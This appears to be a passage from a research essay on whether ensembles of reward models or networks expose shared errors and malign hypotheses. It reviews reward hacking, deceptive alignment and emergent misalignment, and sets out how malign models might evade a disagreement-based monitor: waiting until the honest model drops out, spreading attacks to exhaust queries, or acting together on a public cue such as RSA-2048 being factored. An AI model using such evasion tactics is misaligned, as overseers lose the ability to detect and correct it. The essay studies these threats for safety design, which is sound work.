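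### Errors too rare to find

A shared error does no harm if the optimiser never reaches it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with one judge at a time as the only source of reward. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges accept. For each kind, they calculated the expected number of rewarded examples per training step by multiplying how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it.

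The model almost never produced such answers on its own (19 times in 174,760), and without help it did not learn to exploit them. So in all but three control runs, Lyu and colleagues replaced about a quarter of the examples in an earlier training stage with such answers. One kind of empty answer then took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first kind to do so was always the one with the highest expected number of rewards. No kind took hold in these runs if it started with fewer than about two rewarded examples per step of 256 answers.

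The 69 percent in the earlier calculation is therefore what perfect optimisation would produce, and real training may fall far short of it. An error that affects one answer in 10,000 would come up only about eight times in a 300-step run like this one. Longer runs give such errors more chances to appear, and one exploit can lead to another. In three of four further runs, an empty answer that had started below the threshold later replaced the first winner because the judge accepted it more often.

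The same arithmetic shows how an ensemble can help. Suppose three judges each accept some kind of bad answer 60 percent of the time. If their verdicts are independent, all three accept it 22 percent of the time, so the language model gets far fewer rewards for it. If they accept it on the same questions, the rate stays at 60 percent.

### Inputs that fool many networks

Image classifiers provide a second line of evidence. An *adversarial input* is one altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. An input made to fool one network often fools others, even if they have different architectures and training data.

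*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to patterns that help predict the label on ordinary images but are easy to disturb. People don't notice these patterns, but networks use them because training rewards anything predictive. Networks trained on similar images learn similar patterns, so disturbing one pattern can make all the networks misclassify an image.

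To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels matched only the fragile patterns and looked wrong to people. The networks still classified 44 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Among five architectures, those that learned more from such images were also fooled more often by adversarial inputs designed for a ResNet-50. The fragile patterns therefore explain why many adversarial inputs transfer between networks, but not why all adversarial inputs exist, because some don't exploit predictive patterns.

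*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives a complementary account of what happens inside the networks. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. Networks trained on similar data develop similar interference.

On either account, an ensemble can do well on millions of ordinary images and still be vulnerable to a change that misleads most of its members. Ordinary testing won't reveal this weakness because such changes almost never occur by chance.

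### What a disagreement penalty buys

A penalty on disagreement removes the reward for exploiting errors that only some members make. This lets a designer optimise harder before quality starts to fall, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. But the penalty doesn't remove the reward for exploiting errors that the members share, and it increases the optimiser's incentive to move towards them.

Disagreement can also help repair the reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes using an ensemble to find bad answers that score highly, then adding them to the training data. This made later training more stable but took about three times the usual computation. The method can also miss answers that every member overrates, and finding those requires information from outside the ensemble. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of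 reward-model training, with a larger reward model in place of the human. Reward hacking decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after about three.

This matters more for a consensus scheme that searches for high scores. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does so because it maximises its worst-case reward, while Cohen and colleagues' imitator does not. If an ensemble replaces the agent's set of world-models, the agent will favour plans whose reward every member overestimates, much as Dreamer's predictions drifted into familiar regions where the members agreed.

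Optimisation makes a shared error easier for people to find. A reviewer would probably never see an error that appears in one answer in 10,000, but if it appears in 69 percent of answers, a sample of ten would almost certainly include several examples. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and the overlong summaries by examining what the trained models wrote. A reviewer can do the same only if people can recognise the mistake, and only after the system has started making it.

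## Would a malign hypothesis show up as disagreement?

All the shared errors so far were accidents, whereas a malign hypothesis errs on purpose, at a moment it chooses.

Evidence about accidental errors doesn't carry over to malign ones. Researchers can measure accidental errors with labelled examples and use the rates to help predict errors on similar inputs. A malign hypothesis gets the labelled examples right, because a wrong answer would reduce its weight. Networks that share very few ordinary mistakes could therefore still misbehave on the same signal, and sharing most of them wouldn't rule out opposed goals. We have mostly argument to go on about whether malign hypotheses would err together, much of it from the 2021 comments on michaelcohen's post. Those comments debate the Bayesian imitator, which is an easier case than an ensemble.

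### Different goals and the honest hypothesis

Cohen argued that malign hypotheses would have many different goals and would need to make different false predictions to achieve them. They also can't interact causally, so none can reward or punish another. If two of them hold back for each other's sake, a third that doesn't hold back gains just as much from their restraint, so they have no reason to hold back for one another. If the kept set also includes an honest hypothesis, any malign one that makes a false prediction will contradict it, and the imitator will query.

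The argument from different goals is weak when there are few possible answers. Two malign hypotheses with different goals would probably produce different long plans. But if the question is whether some code is safe to run, there is only one wrong answer, and a false "yes" might suit many goals. Cohen's argument depends almost entirely on the set including an honest hypothesis, whose disagreement triggers a query even when the malign hypotheses all agree.

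A commenter named Ofer suggested that malign hypotheses might cooperate because they partly want the same things. One of them might prefer that another random malign hypothesis seize control, if the alternative is a 0.1 percent chance of seizing control itself and a 99.9 percent chance that someone ends the experiment. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon, since a world run by a random rival would probably contain almost nothing the first hypothesis values. Even if malign hypotheses did cooperate, an honest hypothesis would still disagree with a false prediction. Their willingness to cooperate would matter if there were no honest hypothesis, or if some malign ones had to sacrifice themselves for the others.

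### Waiting for the honest hypothesis to drop out

Hubinger imagined malign hypotheses that start with more weight than the true one and imitate its predictions perfectly. If any deviate early, the system detects the error and reduces their weight. The rest keep matching the true hypothesis until the system no longer consults it, and then all make errors at the same time.

Cohen replied that this never happens if α is low enough, and that if α is too high, malign hypotheses won't have to wait long. The arithmetic of posterior weights supports Cohen, because a perfect imitator never gains weight relative to the true hypothesis, however long it waits.

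This defence assumes that the set contains the true hypothesis. Suppose the best honest hypothesis is only an approximation, and a malign one models the demonstrator slightly better, giving each event a probability of 0.909 where the honest one gives 0.9. After 1,000 observations, the odds have shifted towards the malign hypothesis by a factor of about 21,000, and after 2,000 by more than 400 million. Hubinger's scenario then works. Christiano described how a malign hypothesis might get such an advantage by replacing the designers' prior with a better one, and so inferring the truth from less data.

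### Running out of queries

Christiano's main concern was the number of queries. For example, a system might have 1,000 hypotheses, one true and 999 malign, and face 1,000 dangerous decisions. On most decisions, a single malign hypothesis objects to the right answer and all the others support it. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the malign hypotheses support the same catastrophe and only the true one objects. In every case one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest, so the system has to query nearly every time. The number of queries grows in inverse proportion to the true hypothesis's prior weight, which Christiano expected to be astronomically small.

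Cohen expected far fewer queries. Early on, most wrong hypotheses are not malign, and each answer eliminates a large share of them. The malign ones that survive would tend to attack at the same few moments, because some moments matter much more than others, and one query would then eliminate all of them. They could exhaust the human by spreading out their attacks, but those that attacked first would gain nothing.

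Christiano answered that a hypothesis does badly to attack when many others do. If the chance of being caught then is 99.99 percent, a quieter moment with a little less at stake is better, so competent hypotheses would spread out for selfish reasons. If people will answer only a billion queries and there are two billion such hypotheses, at least one of the two billion best opportunities to attack has at most a one-half chance of being queried. A competent hypothesis can therefore expect to do at least half the harm available at the least valuable of those two billion.

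Cohen objected that the system sees the predictions first and queries whenever they conflict, so it doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous. If an honest hypothesis is sure to stay in the set, a malign one can therefore only shade its predictions slightly, unless the operators raise α after a very large number of queries.

I think the answer depends on whether the operators keep answering queries. If they answer every one, Cohen is right that malign hypotheses can make the system useless but not dangerous. If they can answer only a limited number, Christiano's count applies, and tired operators might raise α.

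The number of queries needed also depends on how many malign hypotheses err at different times. Christiano pointed out that if a malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, about $2^{100}$ malign hypotheses are shorter than the honest one, since we can add bits to the short malign hypothesis. If the extra bits are meaningless, these are all copies that err at the same moment, and one query removes them all. If the bits specify when to err, each hypothesis may need its own query.

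### Kosoy's threshold rule

Kosoy proposed a rule that makes the number of queries explicit. It uses two quantities that the designer has to know in advance:

- ε is an upper bound on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses.
- δ is a lower bound on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The system discards anything lighter from the start.

In the simplest version, there are two possible answers, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. At each step, the algorithm adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each answer. It gives the answer with more weight if that answer leads by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other. Otherwise, it queries and eliminates every hypothesis that was wrong.

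Suppose the malign hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε = 0.05. If answer 0 has weight 0.50 and answer 1 has weight 0.40, the system answers 0. Even if all the malign weight is on 0, removing it would leave at least 0.45 against 0.40, so the benign hypotheses alone would have given the same answer. If the weights are 0.43 and 0.40, the malign hypotheses could account for the whole lead, so the system queries.

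While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the system queries only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each query eliminates about half the weight. It takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries to bring the total down to around ε. After that, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, which can happen about ε/δ times. The total is therefore of order

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

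With ε at one in a thousand and δ at one in a million, that is about 10 queries plus 1,000.

Christiano accepted this for demonstrators who never act at random. For those who do, he expected the number of queries to grow with the square of ε/δ, because malign hypotheses could then shift probabilities slightly instead of giving a plainly wrong answer. He worried more about the ratio itself, which he thought had a significant probability of being $2^{100}$ or more. At a billion queries a second, $2^{100}$ queries would take about 40 trillion years.

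That number comes from a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. If the hypotheses are a trillion bits long, Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the honest one needed 100 bits more than an effective malign one. Cohen's best guess was that the honest one would be shorter, because a malign hypothesis has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a short program can write a longer one and run it, so a program can be shorter than one of its parts. Neither offered a way to measure the difference in length, so ε/δ could be anywhere from harmless to too unfavorable for the method to work.

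Kosoy's rule also assumes that any predictor built only from benign hypotheses is safe, so it doesn't account for errors that benign hypotheses share by accident. If nine benign networks out of ten make the same mistake, the rule will usually follow them.

### Ten networks from one recipe

In the Bayesian debate, both sides could usually assume that the set contained an honest hypothesis, but a deep ensemble contains one only if training produced it. This problem is more basic than failing to sample low-weight hypotheses, because the training procedure might usually produce malign networks.

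Suppose we think a training run has a 10 percent chance of producing a malign network. We could mean that each seed independently has a 10 percent chance, or that there is a 10 percent chance that the recipe produces a malign network with every seed.

| | Each seed has its own chance | The recipe decides |
|---|---|---|
| A given network is malign | 10% | 10% |
| At least one of ten is malign | 65% | 10% |
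| All ten are malign | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

If each seed has an independent chance of producing a malign network, the ensemble is an excellent defence, because one benign member is enough to make the minimum rule abstain. Consensus sampling would need as many safe members as the designer has assumed. But if the training recipe determines whether a network is malign, all the members will turn out the same way, so ten networks are no safer than one.

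Hubinger has given several reasons to expect misaligned systems to have similar goals. Fine-tuning probably preserves most of the goals a network already has, so members fine-tuned from one misaligned network would inherit its goals. Even separately trained networks would tend to learn whichever misaligned goals are simplest or easiest to reach through training. And if misaligned systems help build their successors, they may pass their goals on.

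Shared training data is another reason a malign hypothesis might not show up as disagreement. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned a Llama model on survey answers that matched the majority view of either Democrats or Republicans. Depending on the mixture, the model's score for agreeing with Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. In their wider experiments, the learned preference also carried over, more weakly, to questions the training data didn't cover. Training an ensemble on the same data would push all its members in the same direction.

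Similar networks would also find it easier to coordinate. Cohen objected that cooperation would require a malign hypothesis to spare others whether or not they spared it. But a network that knows the other members were trained the same way has some reason to predict that they will choose as it does. The networks may not need to reason about one another at all. Hubinger pointed out that a network with access to text from the internet can look for signs that it is no longer in training, such as the date or the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor at the time. If ten networks wait for the same public event, they will all err after it without having communicated.

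Kosoy suggested removing such clues by training only on artificial worlds, drawn from a distribution that also covers the real world. Hubinger doubted that anyone could build a competitive system this way.

### Path dependence

Whether the table's left or right column is closer to the truth depends on how much chance affects what a network learns. Hubinger discussed this in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A *deceptively aligned* model behaves well in training only because it is trying to get through it. During training it behaves just like a model that wants what its designers want, so only the inductive bias of training can determine which of the two we get.

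Under *high path dependence*, small differences early in a run can lead to very different final networks. Hubinger's evidence for this includes McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs and reinforcement learning, where the same set-up may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Under *low path dependence*, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution. For this, Hubinger cited networks that memorise arithmetic examples for a long time before settling on an exact algorithm, and Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent produces a given solution about as often as drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible.

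However, Mingard and colleagues' result doesn't show that different seeds converge on the same solution. If training amounts to drawing from a posterior, the draws will be alike only when one solution has nearly all the weight. If malign solutions had half the weight, about half the seeds would produce malign networks, and an ensemble of ten would almost certainly include a benign one. Whether seeds agree may also vary from one behaviour to another, as it did among the BERT runs.

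### How much do goals vary between seeds?

Few experiments have tested this, and none of those described here trained networks to hide a goal and wait to act on it. The closest substitute is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds for each. They compared the models' alignment on a ten-point scale. The table shows how many points models lost when trained on insecure rather than secure code, and an asterisk marks statistically significant losses. The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed.

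| Model | One seed | The other seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the last three as inconsistent across seeds. But all ten figures point the same way, and a result can miss significance with one seed by chance. From the table, I think the seed changed the size of the effect more than its direction, though two seeds is a very small sample.

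*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the share of misaligned answers for three seeds of one insecure-code recipe. The shares were 4.25, 1.75 and 2.75 percent after 180 training steps, and 5.25, 4.25 and 2.25 percent after 375. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The uncertainty is large (the first figure's interval is 0.25 to 11.75 percent), so the seeds may not differ at all.

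Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, and models fine-tuned with different seeds again changed in the same direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used five seeds for each of four combinations of model and harmless dataset. The models fulfilled more unsafe requests after fine-tuning in every case. In the most extreme case, the share they fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent depending on the seed, and some of that range came from randomness in generating the answers.

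Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, deliberately tried to get a different outcome by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which control how fast the weights change during a run. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and was meaningfully better aligned on other questions. This is some evidence for low path dependence, but it covers only one model and one dataset, and the runs may have reached different solutions that were all misaligned.

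Emergent misalignment is an imperfect substitute for a learned goal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data and suggests that it may partly reflect artefacts of the data and tests. An ensemble can also catch a model that gives a bad answer 4 percent of the time much more easily than it can catch a malign hypothesis. Two such models will seldom give the same bad answer at once, whereas malign networks that respond to the same signal would all err whenever it appeared.

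### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

In all these experiments, the runs started from the same pretrained model, so chance could affect only the last stage of training. Repeating the pretraining makes more difference. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small language models. Their safety failures on individual prompts correlated at 0.98 between models when only the fine-tuning seed differed, 0.81 when the pretraining seed differed, and 0.78 when the pretraining data differed too.

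*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) reports the same pattern in models trained on artificial data. Further training without an anchor to the original model made the outputs collapse onto a single symbol for each class of input. In 17 of 18 combinations of pretrained model, class and training method, all eight fine-tuning seeds ended on the same symbol. In two other artificial tasks, seeds that started from the same pretrained model again had similar outcomes, while separately pretrained models had different ones.

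Differences from pretraining can also stay hidden at first. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one partly trained model into branches and finished pretraining each one on different text. After identical instruction training, the branches scored within about one point of each other on tests of refusal, ability and following instructions. Identical preference training then cut one branch's rate of refusing harmful requests by 32 points and another's by 24, with a standard deviation between seeds of less than one point. Networks can therefore agree on every test a designer runs and still respond differently to further training.

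An ensemble is more likely to include at least one benign member if its models are pretrained separately than if they are all fine-tuned from one model. But separate pretraining is much more expensive, and the resulting models still have a lot in common, with a correlation of 0.81.

### Rules and goals in small networks

Researchers can look more directly at what small networks learn in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents had fairly coherent preferences that nothing in training had specified. For 90 percent of held-out pairs, a score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. The shape of the training object usually mattered more than its colour.

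Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the sequence of training tasks alone, which suggests that chance didn't overwhelm the recipe's effect. Task order also mattered but explained a relatively small part of the variation. But they trained each agent with only one seed, so they couldn't directly measure how much two agents from the same recipe differ.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of brackets. On unfamiliar strings, one group of one-layer transformers checked for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other used only the first symbol. Once they had mastered the training task, LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently checked whether the brackets were properly nested. An ensemble of one-layer transformers could therefore contain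 both rules, while an ensemble of LSTMs would probably contain only one. The transformers also differed in width and in how strongly training penalised large weights, so the random seed alone may not explain the split.

### A shared trigger

Even if goals vary between seeds, the ensemble members might learn to act on the same cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on recipes, some of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The models gave more misaligned answers to questions with a maritime setting than to those without one, whatever the share of poisonous recipes.

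GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both learned this association from the same kind of data. Nobody intended a mention of the sea to act as a trigger in either model, and comparing their answers to ordinary questions would have revealed little sign of this. If two different models can pick up the same trigger from their fine-tuning data, ten copies that differ only in seed probably can too.
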